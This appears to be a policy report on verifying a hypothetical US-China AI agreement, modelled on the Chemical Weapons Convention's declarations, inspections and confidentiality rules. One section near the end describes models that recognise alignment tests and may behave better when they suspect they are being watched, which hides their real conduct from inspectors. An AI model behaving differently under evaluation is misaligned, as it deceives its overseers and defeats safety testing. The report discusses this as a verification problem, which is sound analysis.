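In 2024, 76 of the 102 states that submitted annual declarations of past activities met the deadline. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 72 states met the deadline in 2026, four fewer than the year before. China, the United States and Britain were on time. Belgium's declaration for 2024 arrived one day late, but Kuwait filed its declaration for that year on 30 March 2026. Some of the lateness is due to paperwork, since only 69 states had registered for the encrypted channel by April 2026 (OPCW, 2026) and the others must have an official deliver confidential declarations.

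A late report on a chemical plant does little harm because the plant stays in the same place for decades, but a late report on a 39-day training run would be useless.

The errors in trade figures are more serious. Each state reports how much of every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it imported from and exported to each partner country, and the OPCW compares the two sides' figures, a check called cross-matching. A state that wanted to hide an import would have to persuade the exporting state to hide it too.

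For 2023, states declared 1,613 such transfers, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. The importer's and exporter's reports disagreed in 567 of those 807 (70 per cent), involving 89 states. Much of this disagreement can arise without dishonesty. One company may report the weight of a whole mixture, while its customer correctly reports only the weight of the listed chemical in it. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January falls in different years in the two reports.

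With so many innocent errors, a mismatch is weak evidence of cheating. Suppose every illegal shipment produced a mismatch, and nearly all current mismatches are innocent. Since 70 per cent of legal transfers also produce one, finding a mismatch would multiply the odds of cheating by only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The OPCW would have to investigate hundreds of cases a year to find a single cheat.

Schedule 1 chemicals show that better records are possible. States declared 29 transfers of them for 2023, and both the sending and receiving states reported 28 of these. If that error rate is typical, a mismatch would multiply the estimated odds of cheating by about 29. The records probably match better because there are few shipments and both states must notify the OPCW before each one. Twenty-nine transfers are too few to show how the rule would work for thousands.

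Errors also waste inspectors' time. In 2024, incorrect declarations led to three visits to plants that did not qualify for inspection.

Even perfect trade records would leave domestic production unchecked, because a state that makes a chemical and uses it at home has no foreign partner whose figures could be compared with its own. Syria's false declaration stood for years partly because the OPCW had to ask Syria itself about the gaps.

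### A model declaration for AI

To check that a state has declared every training run above the reference agreement's threshold, the other side would need to know about the chips and buildings that could be used for one. The table below shows one possible set of declarations.

| What the state declares | Who reports it | When | Who else holds a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips, by serial number and location | Manufacturers, dealers and owners | At each sale or move | The other party to the sale |
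| Data centres able to perform 10^27 operations within a year | Operators | Before opening, then yearly | Electricity suppliers |
| Training runs above 10^27 operations | Developers | Before the start and after the end | The cloud provider, if the developer rents its chips |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Developers | Before release | Government testers, if they took part |

Data centres would be treated like the CWC's other chemical production facilities, with operators declaring them for what they could do, whatever they were doing at the time. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so performing 10^27 operations in a year takes about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, or about 32,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second each. If the agreement copied the CWC's tenfold gap between the declaration and inspection thresholds, operators would declare any site with more than about 3,200 chips,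 and inspections would begin at 32,000.

The agreement could also borrow the national totals. If a developer divided a run of 2 × 10^27 operations equally among ten firms, each would perform 2 × 10^26 and have nothing to declare. If firms also had to report smaller runs to their national authority, the national total would rise by 2 × 10^27. The other side could then ask why, although the total could not prove that the ten parts belonged to one model.

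Under the CWC's most useful rule on timing, a state that adds an activity after filing its annual forecast must declare it at least five days before the activity begins. AI developers change their plans often, so they would probably use this rule more than the annual forecast. The hand-delivered paper and USB sticks that the OPCW still accepts would be too slow, but a short electronic notice would be enough.

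Developers could report the size of a training run as a range, as phosgene producers do with their output, and leave out the method and the data. The other side needs to know that a run is taking place, where, and on roughly how many chips.

### Chip sales against chip inventories

Chip records are the most promising in the table for cross-matching. Manufacturers give each chip a serial number, so buyer and seller can compare lists of individual items, which is much easier than comparing tonnes of a liquid. For each country, the number of chips at the start of the year, plus those made or imported, minus those exported or scrapped, should equal the number at the end.

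The accounts would need to be far more accurate than the OPCW's trade figures. If a country had five million advanced chips and a one per cent error in its inventory, it could not account for 50,000 of them. Together, those chips could perform 5 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^27 operations in about 231 days. An error of that size would be negligible in chemical trade, but here it could conceal a complete breach of the agreement.

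The check is strongest when a chip crosses a border. If an American company sells 10,000 chips to a Chinese cloud provider, Beijing does not control the seller's sales list, and the Chinese provider would have to declare the same 10,000 serial numbers. If the chips went to a dealer in a third country and then disappeared, the gap would appear in the dealer's inventory, provided the dealer's government also took part.

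Chips made and used in the same country are harder to verify. Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese factories manufacture for Chinese customers, so Beijing has power over every company that holds a record of the sale. Foreign companies' sales of chipmaking machines to China would give only a rough upper limit on the number of chips produced. As Chinese companies replace imports with domestic chips, cross-matching will cover less of China's computing power.

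China would have a similar complaint about American data centres, where the chips' seller and buyer are usually both American. Many of the chips are made in Taiwan, and the factories' shipping records would be a partial outside check. But Beijing claims Taiwan and might refuse to treat those records as foreign evidence, or suspect that Washington had influenced them.

Declarations about training runs and tests are harder to check against other records. A developer that owns its chips may be the only company with a record of the run. If a developer rents chips abroad, the provider's bills give the host country an independent record, but if it rents them at home, both companies answer to the same government. The developer's account of a test is usually the only one unless a second team repeats the test.

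### Candidates in Washington

For the CWC, the State Department is the American national authority, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collects declarations from companies. The bureau also controls chip exports. It therefore knows how to run a treaty declaration and where many American chips have gone, which makes it the obvious candidate to collect AI declarations. But the Commerce Department issued the June order against Anthropic, and a laboratory might fear that its declarations would lead to another order.

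The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also in the Commerce Department, knows more about the models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their systems, but these agreements are voluntary, and the center cannot license or block a model. It also has little protection from politics. Asia Society reports that in April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic.

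The National Security Agency has more influence and its own AI expertise, but it also conducts offensive cyber operations. According to Asia Society, the bodies in both capitals that understand frontier models best often cannot give orders about them.

### Candidates in Beijing

China's national authority for the CWC is in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The ministry also sets industrial policy and technical standards for AI hardware, so it could collect declarations of chips and data centres with the fewest new administrative arrangements. The Cyberspace Administration of China is better placed to collect declarations about models, because its approval process already requires security assessments from developers. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department.

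The Foreign Ministry would probably lead the negotiations, but according to Asia Society it lacks the technical capacity and rank to direct the other agencies. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which its members present as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, would also be a weak choice. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it is a network of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad. It does not test models, although some members do. One member, a research centre under MIIT, also provides services to the military industry.

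### When the authority has other loyalties

An authority that also promotes the industry has a reason to interpret the rules leniently and overlook late or incomplete reports. Local officials may have a stronger reason if a data centre brings investment to their province. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, some local governments under-reported emissions to protect their factories, until Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them.

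MIIT both promotes the Chinese chemical industry and reports on it to the OPCW, a conflict of interest that the CWC tolerates. The arrangement is workable because inspectors can compare a declaration with the plant, and because the state remains responsible for errors whichever ministry made them. An industry ministry would be an acceptable authority for AI if the other side could check its figures against sales records and through visits. Without those checks, its declarations would be little more reliable than the companies' own statements.

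An authority that answered to the security services would be more dangerous. The agency that might order a secret training run would see every report before the other side did and could remove any evidence of the run. It would also learn from the secretariat where the other country's largest data centres are and when they are busy, information useful for espionage or sabotage. Article VII requires states to use confidential information from the OPCW only for purposes of the convention, but no outsider could check whether an intelligence agency had obeyed such a rule.

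A purely civilian authority may not know about military work. MIIT cannot demand records from the Chinese army, and the Commerce Department cannot order the Pentagon to reveal a classified cluster, so either could sign a false declaration in good faith. The CWC deals with this by making the whole state responsible. Britain, for example, declares its military laboratory at Porton Down along with its private factories. Under the reference agreement, someone with authority over both civilian ministries and the armed forces would have to sign the declaration. In China and the United States, that means the president's office or a body close to it.

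The choice of national authority would matter less if the authority did not control the only copy of a company's report. Under the CWC, a national authority could alter a company's figures before sending them on, and the OPCW would have nothing to compare them with until it visited the plant. Under the reference agreement, a company could send its report to the national authority and the joint secretariat at the same time, so that any later change by the authority would show up as a mismatch. A state could still order the company to falsify both copies, but it would have to involve the company's staff in the deception.

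## Routine inspections: how sites are chosen and what inspectors find

Comparing declarations with trade records exposes some errors, but inspectors have to visit a plant to see whether it matches its declaration. OPCW inspectors made 4,891 visits to chemical industry sites in more than 80 states between 1997 and August 2025, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). They now make about 200 a year, and more than 5,000 sites are open to inspection, so most plants wait decades for a visit. States have argued for years about how the OPCW should choose which sites to inspect.

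### Choosing the plants

Inspectors regularly visit sites that handle the most dangerous chemicals. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a UK government guide for firms facing inspection, reports that British sites are inspected on average every two to three years if they are Schedule 1 and every three to four years if they are Schedule 2.

The "other chemical production facilities" are too numerous for that, so the convention requires the OPCW to choose them by a weighted random draw. The weights should reflect a fair geographical spread, what the OPCW knows about each plant, and proposals from member states. Member states have never agreed how to use the proposals, so the OPCW has called its selection method "interim" since 2007.

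When these inspections began in 2000, the OPCW drew a state at random, giving each the same odds, and then drew a plant within it (Gulay and Forman, 2015, *Data Analytics and the CWC*). A plant in a country with two plants was therefore 500 times as likely to be inspected as one in a country with a thousand. Since 2008 the OPCW has drawn directly from all plants, and since 2012 it has directed most inspections to the plants it considers most relevant to chemical weapons.

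It measures relevance with a score, set out in OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011):

Score = N^1.5 × M × P × G × A

N is the number of organic chemical plants on the site. M is 3 if the site makes between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year, and 1 otherwise. P is 7 if any plant makes compounds containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, and 1 otherwise. G is 1, 3 or 7, depending on the type of product. A is the number of years since the last inspection divided by ten, or 1 if inspectors have not visited in the past ten years. A site with four plants, medium output and the highest values for P and G scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 1,176. A site with one very large plant that makes an ordinary product scores 1.

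Each year the OPCW sorts every state's unvisited sites into three equal groups by score. It takes 85 per cent of its first-time visits from the top groups, 10 per cent from the middle and 5 per cent from the bottom, so that any site could be chosen. It also reserves some visits, 20 per cent in 2015, for sites it has inspected before.

The geographical weight is higher per site in states with few sites. In each group, a state receives one point plus half the square root of its number of sites. A state with 4 sites gets 2 points and a state with 400 gets 11, so each site in the larger state has about an eighteenth of the weight. The convention also limits the visits a state can receive in a year to Schedule 3 and other facilities to three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites of these kinds, or 20, whichever is lower. A state reaches the maximum of 20 at 340 sites.

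The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) shows that these rules have spread inspections unevenly. Three-quarters of the states with inspectable plants had almost no unvisited plants left, while four or five states would still have many for years. Some states complained about repeat visits to the same plants, and the OPCW changed the draw in 2019 to make quick returns less likely. Some large producers reached their cap, and the OPCW moved their remaining visits to other countries. Under its guidelines, the OPCW should also visit at least 50 per cent, and preferably 60 per cent, of the states with inspectable plants each year. The plan for 2022 reached 53 per cent.

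Spreading visits widely leaves fewer for the riskiest plants. In 2011 the OPCW expected 54 per cent of these visits to go to sites with a score of 100 or more. In the 2022 plan the share was 40 per cent, though such sites made up only 22 per cent of all inspectable sites. The OPCW also found that within each group a plant's score had little effect on its chance of being selected.

### From the telephone call to the report

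Suppose the British ink maker had used 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol, above the inspection threshold of 10 tonnes. The OPCW must notify the British national authority at least 48 hours before inspectors reach the plant, and the authority telephones the company at once. A phosgene producer or an ordinary organic chemical plant would get five days' notice.

A team usually has two to four inspectors, or up to six if they plan to take samples. At the airport they hand over a mandate signed by the OPCW's Director-General, which names the site and the aims of the visit. British officials check their passports and compare their equipment with an approved list. Two officials and a technical adviser from Porton Down accompany the inspectors throughout. The escorts have to help the inspectors get what they need, protect the company's secrets and keep the team within its mandate.

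The inspectors arrive knowing little about how the factory works, because the declaration does not describe its processes. The company therefore first briefs them for up to three hours on the site's layout, the declared areas and the quantities involved. The inspectors can then tour the site before they propose a plan and agree on it with the company and the escorts. The company can also negotiate limits on what they see.

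Under the mandate, the inspectors check that the declared figures are right, that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody is diverting listed chemicals to weapons. At the ink factory they would look at the storage tanks, reactors and waste treatment, then compare invoices, stock books and batch records with the declared 15 tonnes. If the ink accounted for only 11 tonnes, they would ask where the other four went. They can also analyse samples on site, for instance for traces of mustard gas.

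A visit to a Schedule 2 site can last up to 96 hours, and a visit to a Schedule 3 site or other facility up to 24 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it. The team then has another day to write its preliminary findings, which its leader signs and a state representative countersigns. A confidential final report follows, with any comments from the state. If the inspectors record "uncertainties" in these reports, the Director-General must ask the state to explain them, and must inform the Executive Council if the explanation does not remove them.

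### Results in 2024 and 2025

The OPCW completed 200 industry inspections in each of the past two years. The 2025 figure comes from its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Category | Visits in 2024 | Share of inspectable sites visited in 2024 | Inspector-days per visit in 2024 | Visits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 39% | 21 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 18% | 18 | 49 |
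| Schedule 3 | 10 | 3% | 10 | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 137 | 3% | 8 | 130 |
| Total | 200 | 4% | 11 | 200 |

In 2024 the inspectors recorded no uncertainties. Eleven of their 200 visits raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 the inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations. The OPCW reports that they took and analysed samples on only six visits, compared with eleven in 2015 and none in 2021 or 2022.

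The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year until 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020, during the pandemic, and has not fully recovered. The budget decision (OPCW, 2025) provides for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. Britain wants to return to 241, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). But the Director-General warned in March that worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries might make even the 2026 target impossible to meet.

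### The odds of catching a cheat

Suppose that the OPCW chose among the other chemical production facilities with equal odds. With 137 visits to 4,441 sites, each site's chance of a visit in a year, f, would be about 3.1 per cent, or one visit every 32 years. The chance of at least one visit in n years is

1 − (1 − f)^n

which gives about 27 per cent over ten years. A visit also has to find the breach. If inspectors would notice it with probability d, the chance of discovery becomes

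1 − (1 − fd)^n

The chance of discovery over ten years falls to about 14 per cent if d is one half, and to 3 per cent if d is one tenth. Returning to 241 inspections would help only a little. In 2015, the OPCW planned 169 visits to 4,278 of these facilities, which gave each a 33 per cent chance of a visit in ten years.

The actual chance of inspection varies from site to site. A state with 1,000 sites can receive at most 20 visits a year, so its average site has at most an 18 per cent chance of a visit in ten years, compared with 27 per cent for the average site worldwide. Because the selection formula is public, a government could also reduce the chance of inspection by hiding a weapons project at a site with a low score, or at one that inspectors have just left.

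At these odds, a year in which inspectors find nothing is weak evidence that no one is deliberately cheating. If ten of the 4,441 facilities were secretly making weapons and inspectors had an even chance of noticing on each visit, they would miss all ten in about 86 per cent of years.

Inspectors rarely take samples, which is another reason for doubt. Without samples, they have to judge from equipment, records and conversations whether a plant has made a Schedule 1 chemical, and the company has had up to five days to tidy up. But nerve agents are so poisonous that a plant making them needs special ventilation, sealed equipment and medical precautions, which an experienced chemist could recognise on a tour. The 108 requests for better declarations show that inspectors compare the paperwork with the plant, but not that they would detect a deception, since a company has no reason to hide an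 innocent mistake.

A government that wants chemical weapons would be safer making them at an undeclared site, because routine inspectors do not go there. Routine inspections make declared sites riskier places to hide a weapons programme, and this deterrent effect may be considerable even though inspection reports cannot record it. The clean record is therefore decent evidence that the chemical industry's errors are mostly clerical, but weak evidence that no state has a secret programme.

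### Visiting every large data centre

AI inspectors would have far fewer places to visit than chemical inspectors. The reference agreement would open data centres with about 32,000 or more advanced chips to inspection. Suppose for illustration that China and the United States had 100 such sites between them. Inspecting each site twice a year would take 3,600 inspector-days, at 18 per visit, the average for a Schedule 2 chemical site. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that the OPCW, with about 100 inspectors, spent 3,530 inspector-days on all its missions in 2024, including those in Syria. An inspectorate of about the same size could therefore cover every large declared data centre in both countries.

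The two governments would still have to agree on how to divide the visits. If 70 of the sites were American and 30 Chinese, and each country received the same number of visits, the average American site would get fewer than half as many as the average Chinese one. Giving every site the same number of visits avoids this problem. The negotiators should settle this early, because a cap per country, like the one in the OPCW's rules, protects the states with the most sites, which here would be the states the agreement exists to check.

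Inspectors could quickly check that the declared chips are present. Suppose an operator declares 32,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere. An inspector who picks 100 positions at random and reads the serial numbers has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing (by the same formula as before, with f = 1,000/32,000 and n = 100). The serial numbers also stop the operator from filling the gaps with chips that belong to another site. Undeclared chips are harder to find, because they could be in a locked room that the operator calls storage. Inspectors would have to walk through the whole building and compare its power supply and cooling with what the declared equipment needs.

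Inspectors find it even harder to establish what the chips have been doing. Chemical production can leave residues in pipes and waste for a long time, but a data centre looks the same after an illegal training run as it did before. If an undeclared run takes 39 days, inspectors who visit on two random dates a year have only about a 20 per cent chance of being there during the run. With twelve visits, the chance rises to 74 per cent. A visit could also expose a run that had already finished, but only if the operator's logs reach back to the previous visit and nobody has altered them. On-site inspection therefore depends on tamper-resistant records from the hardware, which inspectors could compare with electricity bills and engineers' accounts.

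Permanent inspectors would solve the timing problem at a few very important sites. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Thirty inspectors at each of 100 data centres would be 3,000 people, so permanent inspection makes sense only for the largest. The missile inspectors also had an easier job, because a missile has to leave by the gate, while a trained model can leave over a network cable or on a pocket-sized storage drive.

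### Testing models that suspect a test

Inspectors might also want to test the models, for example by repeating a developer's declared tests for dangerous abilities. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe, that would be harder than identifying a chemical, because the inspectors would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous.

The results would also be better evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that designs a working cyberattack in front of the inspectors has that ability, but a failure could mean either that the model lacks it or that the inspectors prompted it badly, had too little time, or lacked the software tools that would have helped it succeed.

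The model may even be able to tell that it is being tested. Some recent models have written that they suspect this during alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance whether it deceives users or gets around its restrictions. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, inspectors will miss its bad behaviour, a problem that does not arise with chemical samples.

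A model that suspects it is being tested may still act as it otherwise would. If it suspects a test just as often during real work, its behaviour in tests could also still be a fair sample. The problem is greatest when the model can tell tests from real work. Inspectors could reduce it by building tests from real tasks or by studying records of ordinary use, but those records contain customers' private data and perhaps military secrets.

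Under a treaty, a failed safety test can therefore support an accusation, but passing does not prove that the developer complied. If governments added promises about testing to the reference agreement, they would have to accept much weaker evidence that those promises were kept than they would have for the declared computation.

### Recruiting the inspectors

The OPCW's inspectors are full-time staff, and most have to leave within seven years. With about 100 inspectors, a seven-year limit means replacing at least 14 a year on average. New inspectors need training before they are useful, and even experienced ones need a lot. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 53 inspectors spent a total of 984 days on courses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the organisation is already losing expertise because of the limit, and they advise an AI inspectorate to learn from this.

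However, the case against a limit is weaker in AI than in chemistry. The same article estimates that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work. An engineer who left a laboratory seven years ago would have little direct experience of current models, so an AI inspectorate would need a steady supply of new recruits whatever its rules. It would probably do best to rotate its technical specialists and keep the people who know the procedures and the politics for longer.

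Pay is a harder problem. OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, a vacancy notice that closed in February 2026, offered about $8,727 a month, or roughly $105,000 a year. Senior engineers who work on frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Few chemists turn down an OPCW post for a job at ten times the salary, but good AI inspectors would regularly get such offers. Some would come from the companies they inspect, and an inspector who hopes to work for a laboratory may hesitate to embarrass it. Banning inspectors from joining an inspected company for some years after leaving the inspectorate would remove that conflict of interest, but would make recruitment even harder.

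The shortage matters less for checking serial numbers, power supplies and access logs, which auditors and data centre technicians can do for much less than model researchers cost. Only the people who judge training records and test models need rare skills. Hiring 20 of them at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, compared with about €83 million for the OPCW's whole 2026 budget. Two governments that wanted such an agreement could easily afford this, though a secretariat in which some staff earn ten times as much as their colleagues would be hard to manage.

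Governments could instead lend their own experts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that states inspect each other directly in 95 per cent of the bilateral cases. International inspectors are far more common in treaties with many members. The jointly governed secretariat of the reference agreement would therefore be unusual for a deal between two countries. Borrowed experts would be cheaper and better informed, since many would come from national testing bodies or from the laboratories. But each side would suspect the other's inspectors of spying, and an engineer who had just left a Chinese laboratory would be very unwelcome at an American one. Under the CWC, a state can refuse individual inspectors in advance, and both governments would surely insist on the same right.

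## Protecting secrets during inspections

Refusing particular inspectors protects a company only against those people. Anyone else who visits its plant or reads its declaration in The Hague may still learn something useful to a competitor or a foreign army. The CWC therefore has separate secrecy rules for both civilian and military sites, set out in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex).

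### The Confidentiality Annex, rule by rule

Under the annex, the OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs for its work, and inspectors may not record anything they learn by accident that has no bearing on compliance. An inspector who notices next year's prices on a whiteboard at the ink factory, for example, may not write them down, though he may still remember them.

The OPCW classifies the confidential information it receives by the harm a leak could cause. Its Policy on Confidentiality (OPCW, 2017) defines three levels. "Restricted" information could do some harm and includes routine letters between the OPCW and governments. "Protected" information could do substantial damage and includes inspection reports and unpublished details of industrial processes. "Highly Protected" information could do serious damage and includes samples, site plans, process diagrams and lists of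 customers. The government that supplies a document chooses its level, so one country's declaration may be Restricted and another's Highly Protected.

OPCW staff may see confidential information only if they need it for their work, and a written job description sets the limits for each post. The OPCW must notify a government at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that country. For inspectors, the notice of their proposed appointment counts as this notification.

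Every employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after the job ends. The annex also forbids former staff to disclose secrets, with no time limit, but a signed agreement is more useful in a legal case. Five years is short for a chemical process that a factory may run for thirty, but long for a method of training AI models, which may be out of date in two.

Photographs, plans and other papers that inspectors need only at one plant may stay locked up there instead of going to the OPCW in The Hague, and the team reads them during the visit. The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and the OPCW removes sensitive details, if necessary, before it sends the report to other states. It also tries to store information in a form that does not identify the plant.

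Even with these rules, the OPCW routinely gives member states one another's declarations, whatever their classification, because each state has the right to judge whether the others comply. Receiving governments must protect the declarations according to that classification. An American company's report on its phosgene plant can therefore reach the Chinese government, which is a good reason to have companies report ranges instead of exact output.

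### Managed access at the ink factory

Suppose the British ink maker has a new ink that dries unusually fast. The company wants to protect the recipe, the reaction temperatures and its customers' names while inspectors check its 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol.

Some protections can be agreed before inspectors arrive. A facility agreement between the OPCW and the inspected state sets out, for one site, which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read, how they take samples and which documents stay on site. Schedule 1 sites have one, and so do Schedule 2 sites unless the state and the OPCW agree that it is unnecessary. For other plants, the OPCW concludes one only if the state asks. The company may help with the details, but it is not a party to the agreement.

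Managed access covers whatever the agreement leaves open, and the two sides negotiate it during the visit. The convention lists the usual methods in its rules for challenge inspections, and hosts can take similar measures on routine visits. The company may put away papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may ask the inspectors to choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them, or to send only one person into a sensitive area. The state must still show by other means that it is complying.

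Inspectors at an ink factory may need to account for 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol. The company can give them batch sheets that show the thiodiglycol but black out every other ingredient and replace customers' names with code numbers. The inspectors add up the amounts in the batches, the stock and the waste, and compare the total with the delivery notes. They don't need the reaction temperatures for this, so the company can cover the control panel. If the inspectors suspect that a vessel has held mustard gas, they can analyse a sample with software that reports only chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which keeps the ink's other ingredients secret.

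Covering equipment during an inspection works because the inspectors are asking a narrow question. If a company covered so much that they could not answer it, they could only report an uncertainty. The OPCW's policy forbids states from using confidentiality to conceal a breach, but inspectors cannot tell from a covered reactor whether the company is hiding a recipe or a nerve agent.

### American limits on samples

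The United States has gone further than most members in controlling what inspectors take away. BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures*, the Commerce Department's rules for challenge inspections of private sites, allow a company to take a sample in front of the inspectors and hand it to the leader of the American escorts, who passes it on. The analysis may be limited to checking for scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products.

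Those rules do not cover sending samples abroad. The Senate had already addressed that in April 1997, when it approved the convention and required the president to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis.

The OPCW normally sends samples that need further analysis to at least two laboratories from its approved list. Samples taken in the United States cannot leave the country, so both laboratories would have to be there, where the approved ones work for the government. A state that accused Washington of making nerve agents would therefore have to accept a result from laboratories that answer to the US government. The rule protects American companies, because a sample can reveal a catalyst or an impurity that identifies a process. But China could demand the same rule for AI, so that no training log left its territory, and Washington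 would then have to rely on whatever the secretariat's staff could establish inside China.

### Secrets belong to the state

Under the annex, information is confidential if the state it concerns says so, and the state does not have to give reasons. The Director-General can also classify information whose release might damage a state or the convention.

Eight states have declared chemical weapons, and the OPCW's report for 2024 names seven of them. It calls the eighth "a State Party" because that state exercised its right to classify information and asked the organisation to treat its name as highly protected. Outside experts have long identified it as South Korea, though the South Korean government has not confirmed this. OPCW staff must still keep the name confidential, even though it is no longer secret.

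The OPCW may release information about a plant if the state consents, and the annex does not require the company's consent. If a secret leaks, the company cannot demand an investigation, and investigators consult its representatives only if its government nominates them. In the United States, BIS sends the company the final inspection report. The company may comment, and BIS considers its comments "to the extent possible" when writing the government's comments.

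Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a government decides how to classify its companies' records, whether to let the secretariat release them and whether to complain if they leak. This seldom matters in the chemical industry, because a government usually wants to protect its manufacturers. It could matter a great deal in AI. In 2026 the US government was trying to shut Anthropic out of defence work, and under a treaty with similar rules it would have made these decisions about Anthropic's training records. A government might also want more secrecy than the company does. A Chinese laboratory might want the secretariat to publish a clean inspection report to reassure foreign customers, and Beijing could refuse because the report described a site that the army also used.

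The reference agreement could give companies their own rights, such as classifying their commercial information and requesting an investigation. Governments would probably resist letting a company block a disclosure they needed to prove their own compliance. They would more easily accept a company's right to complain afterwards.

### What happens after a breach

The Director-General must investigate when there is enough evidence that someone has broken the secrecy rules, or when a member state alleges a breach. The investigators can interview staff, examine records and ask a government how it handled the information it received.

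Current OPCW staff who breach confidentiality face disciplinary action. A former employee can receive a written censure, a ban from future OPCW employment, or a loss of financial entitlements. Staff normally have immunity from national courts for their official work. The Director-General may waive it only for a serious breach, and only after the investigation has established who was responsible and that the breach caused damage. A national prosecutor would then have to bring a case.

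The confidentiality annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff. The US act that implements the convention partly fills this gap by letting a company sue the US government for damage that OPCW inspectors cause. The government can then try to recover the money from those responsible.

A state that is not satisfied with the Director-General's report can turn to the Confidentiality Commission. According to the OPCW, the commission's 20 members serve in a personal capacity and have experience in fields such as law, dispute resolution and the chemical industry. Each of the OPCW's five regional groups fills four seats. The commission first tries to mediate. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations, although two states can agree in advance to be bound by its decision.

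The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission appears never to have decided a dispute. OPCW (2016) stated that nobody had asked the commission to resolve one since its establishment in 1997. Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, described a rehearsal of an invented case, to which the Permanent Court of Arbitration sent advisers. OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) notes the commission's 27th meeting and the appointment of three new members but mentions no dispute.

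The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no commercial secret has ever leaked. A company may never learn of a leak, because it cannot tell from a competitor's improved process where the idea came from, and governments may prefer to settle such matters quietly. Still, companies have accepted almost 5,000 inspections and would probably have objected more loudly if they had often lost valuable secrets.

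### The 2018 operation and the Douma leak

The best-known attacks on the OPCW's secrets had little to do with commerce. In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, beside the OPCW's headquarters. Their hired car, parked at the hotel next door, had equipment in the boot for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. The OPCW was then dealing with two cases of direct interest to Moscow, the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal in England and a suspected chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. The Netherlands expelled the men and, that October, made the case public. Russia denied that they had been spying.

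One network held information from many countries, so the officers did not need to bribe an inspector or visit a plant. The OPCW has since strengthened its defences and reports that it finished moving to a new internal network, Citadel, in December 2024. A secretariat that held the training records of every large American and Chinese laboratory would attract far more espionage, including from states outside the agreement.

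Documents from the OPCW's Douma investigation leaked from inside the organisation. In their final report in March 2019, inspectors found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon in the suspected attack in Syria on 7 April 2018. In May 2019 a website published a dissenting engineering assessment that two gas cylinders found in the town had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. This supported the Syrian and Russian claim that the attack was staged. WikiLeaks published an internal email that November and five more documents in December, according to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents*.

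The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) gives the findings of a seven-month inquiry in which outside investigators interviewed 29 people. "Inspector A" wrote an assessment and worked on it with university professors after his team leader had told him not to contact outsiders. He gave the professors a USB drive that he said held only public material, but it contained Highly Protected documents and images. He also sent drafts from a private Gmail account and showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. "Inspector B" left the OPCW in August 2018 and kept discussing Highly Protected information with its staff.

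The inquiry concluded that both men had seriously breached confidentiality, but it did not find enough evidence that either had given the assessment to the website. Both refused to cooperate, and the OPCW had little power to compel former employees. It responded by making training compulsory, requiring staff to declare each year that they understood the rules, and reviewing its procedures.

The inquiry looked into who had broken the secrecy rules, not what had happened in Douma, though it criticised the assessment for relying on incomplete information. A former inspector gave the dissenters' view at a meeting of Security Council members in January 2020, saying that the team had serious misgivings in July 2018 about whether a chemical attack had taken place and that science and engineering should settle the question (United Nations, 2020).

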